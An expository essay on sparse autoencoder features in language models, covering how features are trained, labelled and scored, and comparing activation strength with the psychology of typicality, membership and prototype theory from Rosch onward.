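# Prototype theory, typicality and the activation strength of sparse autoencoder features

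## Sparse autoencoder features, their activations and their labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that state into parts that people can understand. Each part, called a feature, has an activation on every input, which is zero when the feature is inactive and higher the more strongly it responds. In psychology, typicality is how good an example of a category people judge an item to be. Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found in the 1970s that people rank a robin well above a penguin as an example of a bird.

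Suppose that a language model has a feature labeled "birds", and that its activation strength is 9 on a sentence about robins, 3 on a sentence about penguins and 0.5 on a sentence about bats. These numbers could reflect how birdlike each animal is, but the gap between 9 and 3 could also come from the wording of the two sentences, and the 0.5 could be spillover from another feature for flying animals. The label is also uncertain. If its author looked only at the texts with the highest activations, and all of those were about songbirds, then "birds" is a guess about the texts with lower activations.

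### From neurons to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Trying to understand the model by finding out what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, a single neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

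One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, or direction in the space of possible internal states. These directions overlap, but they seldom interfere with each other as long as few features are active at once. Superposition may not be the only cause. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy case in which a lone neuron gives better predictions when it fires on two unrelated things than when it fires on one.

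An SAE tries to recover the separate directions. Let x be the model's internal state at one token, a list of m numbers, and let n be the number of features in the dictionary, normally much larger than m. The encoder computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W is a learned table of weights with n rows and m columns, b is a list of n learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result z is a list of n activation strengths, one for each feature. For the feature numbered i, the encoder multiplies x entry by entry with row i of W, adds up the products, adds the offset bᵢ, and keeps the total if it is positive. The further x extends in the direction of that row, the higher the strength. The decoder then rebuilds the state as a weighted sum:

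x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + c

Each dᵢ is the learned direction of feature i, a list of m numbers; c is one more learned offset; and x̂ is the reconstruction. In the basic version, training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total activation, weighted by λ, which drives most strengths to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained such networks on 8 billion internal states from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

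This objective does not refer to human concepts or typicality. An activation strength is a coefficient, the amount of one direction used to rebuild x. Researchers nevertheless often interpret it in terms of concepts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *DECODE* that the strength can quantify how strongly a concept is present in an input. That is a reasonable working assumption, but it needs separate evidence.

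The penalty reduces the number of nonzero strengths, but it also shrinks those that remain. Two popular variants avoid this shrinkage. The TopK variant, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values on each token, setting the rest to zero. The JumpReLU variant of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each feature its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

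Both changes affect weak activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that an encoder's raw output is high when a feature is present and low, though not always negative, when it is absent, so a plain ReLU lets some false positives through. With a threshold of 1, the bat's 0.5 would become zero, while the robin's 9 and the penguin's 3 would stay the same. Under TopK, whether the bat's activation was kept would depend on how many other features responded more strongly to the same token. The SAE's design therefore partly determines whether a bat counts as a weak case of "birds" or as no case at all.

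### The shape of a feature's activations

A typical feature is inactive on almost all inputs. Kim and colleagues report that under 1 per cent of features have a non-zero value on a given input. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) studies SAEs, some with about 131,000 features, in which fewer than 60 features are non-zero at a time and most fire on less than 0.1 per cent of the text. A few features never fire. In one dictionary of 4,096, Bricken and colleagues found 168 that stayed at zero over 100 million examples. Features that fire often are even rarer. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that in a JumpReLU or TopK dictionary of 131,000 features, fewer than 0.06 per cent are active on more than a tenth of tokens.

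Among the non-zero values, weak ones are common and strong ones are rare. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) call their features heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. They argue that interference from the other active features should add up to a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so a real feature should stand out by its heavier tail. This idea has modest support, since the correlation across their features between how lopsided the distribution is and how well a label predicts the activations is only about 0.2.

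Some features have activations that cluster around two peaks. The benchmark *ContextBench* (2025) includes five of these among its 205 features, but the features were picked by hand, so the benchmark doesn't show how common this pattern is.

Activation strengths are also hard to compare between features, so a 9 on a "birds" feature need not mean the same as a 9 on a "fish" feature. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) reports that the highest value a feature reaches over 17.5 million tokens varies widely across features, so the study divides each activation by that feature's own maximum.

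Researchers often group a single feature's activations by decile. They sort all the non-zero activations by strength and cut the list into ten groups of equal size, so the top decile holds the strongest tenth. Bricken and colleagues instead cut the range into 11 intervals of equal width between zero and the maximum. When the distribution has a heavy tail, the two methods group activations very differently. If "birds" fires 1,000 times, with a maximum of 10, and 900 of those activations are below 2, the top decile runs from 2 to 10, while the three lowest equal-width intervals hold at least nine-tenths of the examples. The penguin, at 3, would be in the top decile and also in the bottom third of the range. Any claim about what "weak" activations contain therefore depends on which method the researcher used.

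### How a feature gets its label

Features come out of training numbered but unlabelled. A dictionary may contain tens or hundreds of thousands of them, too many for people to read through the examples for each one, so language models do most of the labelling. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for neurons, using GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Others soon applied the procedure to SAE features.

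Paulo and colleagues describe a version of the pipeline that many later studies build on. They first run the language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they then pick 40 extracts of 32 tokens, mark the tokens that activate it, and list the activation strengths after each extract. An explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B in their study, is asked to describe concisely what the 40 extracts have in common. Its answer is the label, which depends considerably on which extracts it sees. Finally, a scorer, also a language model, uses only the label to predict the feature's behaviour on fresh extracts. Writing labels for a million features costs an estimated $200.

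The labels range from specific to nearly meaningless. For two of the first five features in one dictionary, Cunningham and colleagues obtained the labels "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", which scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object", which scored −0.11.

Those two figures are simulation scores. In simulation, the scorer guesses the activation strength at every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the guesses and the true values, where 1 means perfect agreement up to a change of scale and 0 means none. Detection is a simpler test in which the scorer reads whole extracts and judges which of them activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each extract are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. For a label about the "tight end" position in American football, the scorer should accept an extract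 with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" and "men" marked. Researchers often report detection and fuzzing as balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on activating and non-activating extracts, so random guessing scores 0.5.

The same label can score very differently under different methods. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the label "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could distinguish links from other text but could not predict which part of a link the feature would fire on.

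Detection and fuzzing treat a feature as either active or inactive, so a label could score perfectly on both without helping to explain why the robin activates a feature more strongly than the penguin. Simulation uses activation strengths, but its usual test set mixes a feature's strongest extracts with random ones on which the feature is mostly inactive. Bricken and colleagues point out that this in effect tests whether the scorer can tell large activations from zero. A high score on such a test set is therefore weak evidence that a label explains differences in activation strength. For a fairer test of this, Bricken and colleagues drew half of their examples from across the whole range of activations and compared ranks instead of raw values.

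The scores may be unreliable even as measures of how well a label predicts whether a feature is on or off. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. The non-activating extracts carried 3.6 marks on average and the activating ones 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was told how many the non-activating extracts carried, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the label. Chen found no sign that the models were exploiting the count, but it is hard to credit their score to the label when a rule that ignores the label does better. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that choices such as the text corpus and the random draw of examples account for more of the variation in scores than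 the type of SAE does. Detection was the most stable of the measures they tried, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout.

A label's sensitivity is the share of activating inputs that it covers, and its specificity is the share of non-activating inputs that it excludes. If a bird feature fires on penguins but is labelled "songbirds", the label lacks sensitivity. If a feature fires only on songbirds but is labelled "animals", the label lacks specificity. Balanced accuracy in detection is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

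A label's specificity is easy to overestimate because features are rarely active. Gao and colleagues recall a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the much broader explanation "stop" scored highly. Random text seldom contains the word "stop", so a test on random text will hardly ever catch the error. Even 99 per cent specificity can leave many false positives. If a feature fires on one extract in a thousand, and its label covers all of those extracts and excludes 99 per cent of the rest, then out of a million extracts the label picks out 1,000 correctly and 9,990 wrongly.

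The same two words sometimes describe the feature itself. Bricken and colleagues call a feature specific when the expected kind of text is usually present whenever the feature is on, and sensitive when the feature is usually on whenever that kind of text is present. In their example, a feature for Arabic script, 81 per cent of all the tokens that activate the feature are Arabic. The share rises from 25 per cent where the feature is barely active to 98 per cent where its activation strength exceeds 5. The feature also fails to activate on some Arabic text, such as the prefix for "the", which activates a different feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) also uses "sensitivity" in this sense, and tests whether features respond to newly generated text that resembles their known examples.

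The more strongly the Arabic feature activates, the more likely the text is to be Arabic, but it is not necessarily a better example of Arabic. A label can be accurate over a feature's entire range even if activation strength is unrelated to what people find typical. The birds example therefore raises two separate questions. The first is whether activation strength tracks typicality, so that a robin activates the feature more strongly than a penguin for something like the reason people consider it a better example of a bird. The second is whether the label also describes the feature's weaker activations.

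## Typicality: what Rosch and her colleagues measured

Psychologists began to measure typicality because it did not fit the theory of concepts that most of them used. In that theory, which Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, trace back to Aristotle, a concept is a definition made up of features that are singly necessary (every member has each of them) and jointly sufficient (anything with all of them is a member). For example, a square is a closed figure with four equal sides and equal angles. All figures that meet this definition are full and equal members of the category.

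Smith and Medin add that a feature is not necessary just because all members happen to have it. A bachelor must be male and unmarried, but going without a wedding ring would not be part of the definition even if no bachelor wore one. They also say that definitions are nested, so the definition of "robin" contains everything in the definition of "bird", plus whatever sets robins apart. Someone should then be able to decide whether a robin is a bird by comparing the two lists of features, and do the same for a penguin.

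### Doubts about definitions

The theory suited laboratory experiments, because from Clark Hull's work in 1920 onward, psychologists invented visual categories out of simple features and could decide which features were necessary. It was harder to apply to everyday concepts. In a book published in 1953, after his death, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common, and Smith and Medin use his example to show how each candidate fails. Competition between players cannot be necessary, because solitaire has one player. Having a winner cannot be necessary either, because nobody wins at ring-around-a-rosy. Amusement is neither necessary nor sufficient, since professional footballers may get none from a match, and whistling is amusing without being a game. Wittgenstein suggested that games are related by many overlapping similarities, as the members of a family are.

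Unclear cases caused further doubt. People hesitate over whether a tomato is a fruit, and McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, found that people disagree with one another, and with their own earlier answers, on questions such as whether bookends are furniture.

Smith and Medin do not think either argument disproves the theory. The defining features of "game" may exist even though nobody has found them, perhaps because people have looked for visible features when the definition rests on abstract ones. Someone who is unsure whether a tomato is a fruit may have an incomplete concept of fruit, or may have two definitions, one botanical and one culinary. The typicality experiments are harder to reconcile with the theory, because a definition that robins and penguins both meet does not explain why people consider the robin a better example of a bird.

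### Rating how good an example is

In a study published in 1973, Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate six items from each of eight categories. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she extended the method to ten categories of 50 to 60 items each: fruit, bird, vehicle, vegetable, sport, tool, toy, furniture, weapon and clothing. The final sample was 209 students. Rosch first explained to them that an orangish red is still red but a poorer example than a "true" red, and that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese a less doggy one. She also told them that the judgment had nothing to do with how much they liked an item. The students rated each item from 1 (a very good example of their idea of the category) to 7 (a very poor fit or not a member at all).

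The average ratings were very stable. When Rosch split the students at random into two halves, the two halves' averages correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category. Averages from students on the west and east coasts of the United States correlated at 0.92 or higher. In nine of the ten categories, 95 per cent of the students gave the top item a 1. Six of the categories had also appeared in the 1973 study, and the six items in each kept the same order whether people rated just those six or rated them among dozens of others.

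Averages over a hundred people can agree closely even when individuals don't. *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories* (Uyeda and Mandler, 1980) repeated the exercise with 30 items per category and 50 students rating each one, and it reports standard deviations as well as means. The robin averaged 2.16, with a standard deviation of 1.39, and the chicken averaged 4.32, with a standard deviation of 2.06. Some students must therefore have thought the chicken a good example of a bird and others a very poor one.

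Their averages correlated with Rosch's at above 0.92 for clothing, furniture and fruit, but at only 0.713 for birds. This is likely because the 30 birds had more similar ratings. The birds' means ran from 2.04 for the dove to 4.74 for the vulture, while the means for fruit ran from 1.14 for the orange to 5.28 for the tomato and the avocado. When ratings are that close, small differences between two groups of raters can change the order of the items. If the activation strengths of a neural network's "birds" feature correlated with human ratings at 0.7, they would match the ratings about as well as one group of students matched another.

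Rosch wanted common nouns for things that a picture could show, so she left out categories such as "number" and "relative". Her ratings therefore include nothing comparable to many language model features, which have labels like "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters".

### Speed, order and priming

Rosch also looked for typicality in tasks that did not mention it, in case it was a product of asking people about it. In the 1973 study she timed people as they judged sentences such as "A robin is a bird", and the typicality ratings predicted their response times. *Principles of Categorization* (Rosch, 1978) reviews later work and reports that people are invariably faster to say "true" for more typical members of natural-language categories. The gap in response time between good and poor examples was much larger for ten-year-olds than for adults, which Rosch took as a sign that children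 learn the typical members first.

A supporter of definitions could fairly reply that the theory concerns what people store, not how fast they use it, but this would leave the difference in speed unexplained.

Typicality also affects which members come to mind. William Battig and William Montague had asked college students in the 1960s to list members of various categories, and Rosch found that the order and frequency of their answers correlated with her typicality ratings. Typicality also affects which words fit in a sentence. In a sentence describing twenty or so birds that perch on telephone wires and twitter in the morning, "sparrows" can replace "birds", but "turkeys" makes the sentence ridiculous. English speakers can also say that a penguin is technically a bird, but it would be odd to say that of a robin.

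Rosch's 1975 priming experiments tested what a category name brings to mind. Rosch showed people two pictures or two words and asked them to decide as fast as possible whether both belonged to the same category. On some trials, they heard the category's name two seconds beforehand. When the two items were identical, hearing the name sped up responses to good examples of the category and slowed responses to poor ones. When the items were different members of the same category, the name helped by the same amount regardless of how typical they were.

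Rosch reasoned that a name can help only if it supplies information that the task requires. Hearing "furniture" would then bring to mind something that resembles a chair more than it resembles a poor example of furniture. To check that this happened before the pair appeared, she repeated the experiment with the name and the pair presented together, so that nobody had time to prepare. She concluded that the effect on identical pairs came from what people had called to mind in advance, but that part of the benefit for the other pairs arose while people were making the decision. In a further experiment she asked only whether the two items were physically identical, and the effects of advance priming disappeared. Rosch inferred that people were now encoding the items at a different level. In an earlier study of hers, by contrast, colour names had sped up responses to good examples and slowed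 down responses to poor ones even when the task was to judge physical identity.

### Family resemblance

None of this explains why the robin is typical. One possibility is that people have heard "robin" and "bird" together more often. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) instead proposed an explanation based on the structure of the category, using Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance. For example, if four items have the attributes AB, BC, CD and DE, each shares an attribute with a neighbour, but no attribute belongs to all four. Rosch and Mervis predicted that the most typical members of a category would share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with members of other categories.

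To test the first half of this, they took 20 items from each of six categories and gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to write down its attributes. Twenty students described each item. Two judges struck out attributes that were plainly false, and added an attribute to an item if students had listed it for another item and it was plainly true of this one too. Each attribute then received a weight, the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family-resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its attributes:

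score of item i = sum of nₐ over every attribute a that item i has

where nₐ is the number of members with attribute a.

An invented example with five birds and six attributes shows how the score works. Four of the birds fly, so "flies" has a weight of 4. Three perch in trees, so that attribute has a weight of 3, and the other four attributes each have a weight of 2. The table shows each attribute's weight for every bird that has it.

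| Bird | Flies | Perches in trees | Is small | Sings | Swims | Eats fish | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | – | – | 11 |
| Sparrow | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | – | – | 11 |
| Eagle | 4 | 3 | – | – | – | 2 | 9 |
| Duck | 4 | – | – | – | 2 | – | 6 |
| Penguin | – | – | – | – | 2 | 2 | 4 |

None of the six attributes applies to every bird in the table, so none is necessary for being one of these birds. The robin and the penguin share none of them, but the duck connects the two, since it flies like the robin and swims like the penguin. The scores still put the birds in a sensible order, which matches the ratings Uyeda and Mandler collected for the four that were also on their list (2.16 for both robin and sparrow, 2.56 for eagle and 3.94 for duck). This match isn't evidence for the theory, because the attributes were chosen to make a clear example.

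The table differs from the real data in two ways. It omits attributes that all the birds share, such as feathers and laying eggs. Each of these would have a weight of 5 and raise every score equally, so the order would not change. The table also gives the robin more attributes than the penguin, which raises its score. Rosch and Mervis found that items within a category had roughly equal numbers of attributes, so the differences in their scores came mainly from how widely each attribute was shared.

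In the real data, the rank correlation between family resemblance and rated typicality ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Using the logarithm of each weight, so that very common attributes counted for less, hardly changed the results. The choice of items probably contributed to these high correlations. Rosch and Mervis had picked the 20 items in each category to cover the full range from good to poor examples, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

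In four of the six categories only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. Even the shared attributes were often useless as definitions, since "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of many other things. The typical members, however, had much in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes and the five least typical shared two; for fruit the numbers were 16 and none. Rosch and Mervis think people feel sure that a category has a common essence, even when they cannot name it, because they are thinking of the most typical members.

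A separate test used similarity ratings instead of lists of attributes. Fifteen people per category rated how similar every pair of items was. A statistical method called multidimensional scaling then turned the ratings into a map in which similar items lie close together. The items with the highest family-resemblance scores lay nearest the centre of the map, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.95 across five categories.

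Rosch and Mervis tested the second half of the prediction, about other categories, with pictures of chairs and cars. They counted how many attributes each chair shared with sofas, stools or cushions, and how many each car shared with trucks, buses or motorcycles. The more attributes an item shared with these other categories, the less typical people had rated it, with correlations of −0.67 for chairs and −0.86 for cars.

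### Categories made in the laboratory

All of these results are correlations, and everyday categories have a long history of use. Rosch and Mervis therefore made up categories of letter strings so that they could vary the structure directly. One category consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. No letter occurs in all six, and the family-resemblance scores rise from 15 for the strings at either end to 21 for the two in the middle. The letters within each string were scrambled, so the students did not see this pattern laid out. They learned to sort the strings of two such categories by trial and error, kept sorting for speed, and then ranked the strings by how well they fitted their idea of the category.

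For categories built this way, students made an average of 2.8 errors on the strings with the highest scores and 5.5 on those with the lowest. After practice, they took 560 milliseconds to classify the high-scoring strings and 692 to classify the low-scoring ones, and they ranked the high-scoring strings as much more typical. In a control category, where every string had the same score, none of these differences was significant.

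This rules out any prior association between an item and its category, but Rosch and Mervis acknowledge one ambiguity. The letters in the middle strings were also the ones students saw most often, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of sharing attributes from the effect of containing familiar ones. Their next experiment gives better evidence on this point. They took the control strings, which had all been equally typical, and taught them alongside a contrasting category that used some of the same letters. Students made 12.6 errors on the strings that overlapped most with the contrasting category, compared with 7.1 on those that overlapped least, and ranked the high-overlap strings as far less typical. An item's typicality can therefore change when the alternative categories change, even if the item and its own category stay the same.

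Rosch summarises experiments from 1976 in which she, Carol Simpson and Scott Miller taught people three kinds of artificial category, controlling how often each item appeared. In one kind, the typical items were those closest to a central configuration; in another, those with average values on each attribute; and in the third, those with the most family resemblance. In all three, people learned the typical items faster and, after training, were quicker to verify that those items were members. When asked to list the members, they named the typical ones first and most often. Hearing the category's name in advance helped or hindered them depending on an item's typicality, as it had with furniture and fruit.

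Item frequency cannot explain these results. They also show that quite different structures produce the same set of effects, so it is hard to infer the structure from the effects. In natural categories, too, typical members tend to have average values on attributes such as size, although some categories are organised around an ideal instead.

### Prototypes, exemplars and the limits of the evidence

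The experiments show that people give graded and largely consistent typicality ratings, and that these ratings predict how they behave in other tasks. What mental representation produces this effect is a separate question, but the term "prototype theory" is often used for both the effect and its explanation. Evans and Green (2006) describe prototype theory as less a theory of how knowledge is represented than a series of findings. Rosch and Mervis call family resemblance a descriptive principle, to distinguish it from an account of mental processing.

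The prototype model, one such account, holds that people store a summary of each category and judge an item by its similarity to that summary. The summary may not match any real member. In the bird example, it could be the list of weights (4 for flying, 3 for perching in trees and 2 for each of the rest), and an item's similarity would be the sum of the weights for the attributes it has. Like the definitional theory, this model assumes a single description for the whole category, but it doesn't require an item to have any particular attribute.

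Such a sum can rank a nonmember above a member if the list leaves out attributes that all members share. A bat flies and is small, so it scores 6 on the six attributes, more than the penguin's 4. Adding feathers and egg-laying, at 5 each, raises the penguin to 14 and leaves the bat at 6. Attributes that all birds share don't change how birds rank against each other, but they do a lot to separate birds from everything else.

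The arithmetic is close to that of an SAE encoder, but Rosch and Mervis got their weights by counting how many category members had each attribute, while an SAE learns its weights in training. The similar form makes it plausible that an activation could behave like a typicality score, but it doesn't make this likely for any particular feature.

On the exemplar model, people store individual members of a category rather than a summary, and judge a new item by its total similarity to all of them. This predicts much the same typicality ratings as the prototype model, and in the simplest case exactly the same ones. Among the stored birds in the table, the robin shares four attributes with itself, four with the sparrow, two with the eagle, one with the duck and none with the penguin. The total is 11, the same as its family-resemblance score, because both methods add up the same entries in a different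 order. The two models' predictions differ when similarity falls steeply with each mismatch, so that a few close matches count for more than many loose ones. An exemplar model can then preserve facts that a list of separate weights loses, such as that the small birds in the table are also the ones that sing. Average typicality ratings are seldom detailed enough to show the difference.

Rosch warned in 1978 that to speak of "the prototype" of a natural category is "simply a convenient grammatical fiction", since researchers have measured judgments of how typical things are. She denied that prototypes amount to a theory of how people process, represent or learn categories. People might arrive at the same ratings by counting attributes, by storing examples, or because someone once told them "Now that's a real coat". Likewise, if a feature's activation strengths closely followed human ratings,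 that would not show that the neural network stores a prototype.

Rosch thought the findings counted against any model of categorisation which predicts that people verify good and poor examples equally fast, or that they search through a category at random. She also thought that necessary and sufficient attributes alone could probably not account for all the known facts. A mixed theory is still possible, and Smith and Medin supply its parts. A concept may have a definition at its core and a separate procedure for identifying members quickly by how they usually look. The ratings would then reflect the procedure and provide little evidence about the definition. This idea has some support, since people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, although every odd number meets the definition equally well.

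## Four gradients that are easily confused: typicality, membership, confidence and intensity

The ratings of odd numbers show that how typical something is of a category is separate from whether it belongs to the category. People also grade things by how confident they are about them and by how intensely they have some quality. When a feature activates more strongly on one input than on another, the difference could reflect any of these four gradients.

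Membership, unlike typicality, is whether an item belongs to the category. Some theorists think membership comes in degrees and score it from 0 for clear non-members to 1 for clear members. Confidence is how sure someone is that the item belongs. It can change as that person learns more, even if the item stays the same. Intensity is how much of some quality an item has or expresses, such as the loudness of a noise or the anger in a word.

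A penguin is an atypical bird but a full member of the category. Hampton and Jönsson, in *Typicality and Compositionality*, make the same point about the ostrich. A bat is small and flies, so it resembles many birds, but it is not one. People disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit. "Furious" expresses more anger than "annoyed", but that does not make it a better example of an emotion word.

People may hesitate over the tomato either from ignorance or because it really is a borderline case, so it does not separate confidence from membership. A cleaner example is whether 349,231 is prime, which Hampton (1998) mentions in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*. The answer is yes or no, but most people would be unsure of it without a calculator. Conversely, someone may be quite certain that a colour halfway between blue and purple is only partly blue.

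### The argument from odd numbers

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, used categories with sharp definitions to attack a common inference. Many psychologists had taken Rosch's graded ratings as evidence that categories such as fruit have no sharp definition, and that items belong to them by degrees. The argument against this has three premises and a conclusion:

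1. If graded ratings proved that membership is graded, then every category with graded ratings would have graded membership.
2. People give graded ratings to odd numbers and even numbers.
3. Membership in these categories is not graded, since a whole number is either odd or even.
4. Graded ratings therefore do not prove that membership is graded, whether the category is odd numbers or fruit.

The second premise rests on two experiments. In the first, Armstrong and her colleagues repeated Rosch's 1973 rating task with four ordinary categories (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four with definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). People gave graded ratings for all eight. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, report that people rated 8 a better even number than 34. In the second experiment, people had to verify sentences quickly,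 and they took less time to confirm that 8 is even than that 34 is.

A third experiment tested whether ordinary people accept the third premise. Armstrong and colleagues asked new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree, and then gave them the rating task. According to Laurence and Margolis, all the participants said that even numbers are an all-or-none category, and many said the same of fruit. The participants still tended to rate 8 above 34, so the ratings cannot have come from a belief that 34 is less even than 8.

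The argument is sound, but it only removes one reason for thinking that fruit has graded membership. It does not show that membership is all-or-none. Kalish (1992) makes this point in *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories* and concludes that researchers need to ask about membership directly.

Laurence and Margolis suggest that a defender of prototypes can accept the argument by giving up the link between prototypes and graded membership. People may store the usual signs of being a bird, such as flying and singing, and rate a robin highly because it shows many of them. If they treat these only as signs, they have no reason to think that an ostrich, which shows fewer, is any less of a bird. Armstrong and colleagues outline a mixed theory that combines a definition with an identification procedure, though they also argue that lists of features are too poor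 to describe mental categories in general.

Adding a definition brings back the problem that everyday concepts are hard to define. Even where a rule seems obvious, people do not always apply it. In an earlier experiment that Hampton recounts, people read about an animal whose parents were both zebras but which looked and behaved like a horse because of a special diet. Only a third said it was really a zebra.

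Hampton replies by limiting the scope of prototype theory. He grants that "prime number" and "grandmother" have definitions and lie outside it, and defends it for the many everyday concepts that seem to have none. This is reasonable, but it means that graded ratings alone are not enough to determine which kind a concept is. The same is true of graded activations in a neural network. A feature for even numbers that responded more strongly to 8 than to 34 would match the human ratings, even though evenness has a sharp boundary.

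### Disagreement and changes of mind

McCloskey and Glucksberg had already collected membership judgments separately from typicality ratings. In *Natural categories*, 30 students answered yes or no to whether one thing belonged to a category, for 540 pairs such as apple and fruit, in two sessions a few weeks apart. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were. The first group agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about highly typical items, such as a chair as furniture, and just as consistently about unrelated items, such as a cucumber as furniture. They disagreed and changed their answers mostly on items of intermediate typicality.

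According to a passage quoted in *Concepts Don’t Work That Way*, the students reversed 22 per cent of their answers about the intermediate items and under 3 per cent of their answers about the best examples and the clear non-members. Careless answering would have produced reversals for all kinds of item, so the students were probably unsure about the intermediate ones.

Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, warns against using the share of people who say yes too directly as a measure of degree of membership. If 60 per cent of people call chess a sport, each person may be wavering, with a 60 per cent chance of saying yes, or 60 per cent may firmly believe it is a sport and the rest that it is not. The repeated sessions suggest a mixture of the two. People did change their minds, but they agreed with themselves more than with each other, so some of the disagreement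 came from stable differences between individuals.

Kalish asked 19 students to rate the same items for both typicality and membership. The scale had an absolute answer at each end ("not at all a bird" and "completely a bird") and seven steps in between. For the category "female", about 80 per cent of membership answers were absolute, compared with 46 per cent of typicality answers, which suggests that the students understood the difference between typicality and membership. Fewer than 10 per cent of membership answers for the hummingbird fell between the two ends, but 40 per cent did for the penguin, even though penguins are biologically full members of the bird category.

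Kalish could not rule out that typicality had influenced the membership ratings, so a second study avoided ratings. Twenty other students read about two people who disagreed over whether a strange animal was, for example, a lizard, and decided whether one of them had to be wrong. The students accepted that both people could be reasonable more often for animals (42 per cent for lizards and 20 per cent for dogs) than for defined categories such as even numbers.

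These results give some support to graded membership, but they have another explanation. Students in Kalish's pilot work said that the two people might be using different criteria, such as biology and appearance. If each criterion has a sharp boundary, the in-between answers could come from doubt about which criterion to use.

### One scale or two

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1997 that typicality and membership do not have a common source. Robins and penguins are equally birds but not equally typical, so the two measures cannot be the same. Osherson and Smith added that membership stops at 1, while typicality may have no upper limit. A perfect apple that is perfectly red is a better example of a red apple than of an apple, and if it is round and shiny, it is a better example still of a round, shiny, red apple. Likewise, the crueller someone is, the better an example of a bully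 they are.

Hampton answers with the threshold model, in which both measures depend on a single quantity, the item's similarity S to the prototype:

T = t(S) and M = m(S)

Here T is typicality and M is membership. The function t keeps rising as similarity increases. The function m stays at 0 for very dissimilar items, rises through a borderline region, and then stays at 1. If L and H are the lower and upper ends of that region, one version of the model is:

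- M = 0 when S is below L
- M = 2[(S − L)/(H − L)]² from L to the midpoint
- M = 1 − 2[(H − S)/(H − L)]² from the midpoint to H
- M = 1 when S is above H

Suppose L is 2, H is 6, and typicality equals similarity. An item with a similarity of 3 has a membership of 0.125, one at 4 has 0.5, and one at 5 has 0.875. A penguin at 7 and a robin at 10 both have a membership of 1, but the robin is more typical. A single scale would therefore produce the pattern that Osherson and Smith observed with robins and penguins.

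Membership and typicality can also depend on the same scale even though they have different upper limits. Above a certain pitch, everyone agrees that a piano note is high. Notes above that point are increasingly good examples of a high note, but people use pitch for both judgments. For categories of this kind, Hampton allows the underlying scale to include closeness to an ideal as well as similarity to the average member. The apple example compares one object with a series of increasingly specific categories, so it does not show that typicality is unlimited within any one of them.

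In fuzzy logic, sentences have degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and a statement joined by "and" is as true as its less true half. If "a tomato is a fruit" has a value of 0.5, then the contradiction "a tomato is a fruit and not a fruit" also has a value of 0.5. *Prototype theory and compositionality* (Kamp and Partee, 1995) instead uses supervaluation, which considers all the acceptable ways of drawing a precise boundary around a category. Each boundary puts the tomato either inside or outside the category, so the contradiction is always false.

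In supervaluation, an item's degree of membership in a category is the share of the category's possible boundaries that include it. If the borderline region for tall men runs from 170 to 180 centimetres, a man of 172 centimetres is tall to a degree of 0.2, because a fifth of the possible cut-off heights are below his. Clear members are inside every boundary, so they all have a degree of 1. Robins and penguins are both clearly birds, so supervaluation cannot explain why robins are more typical, and Kamp and Partee concluded that typicality needs a separate account.

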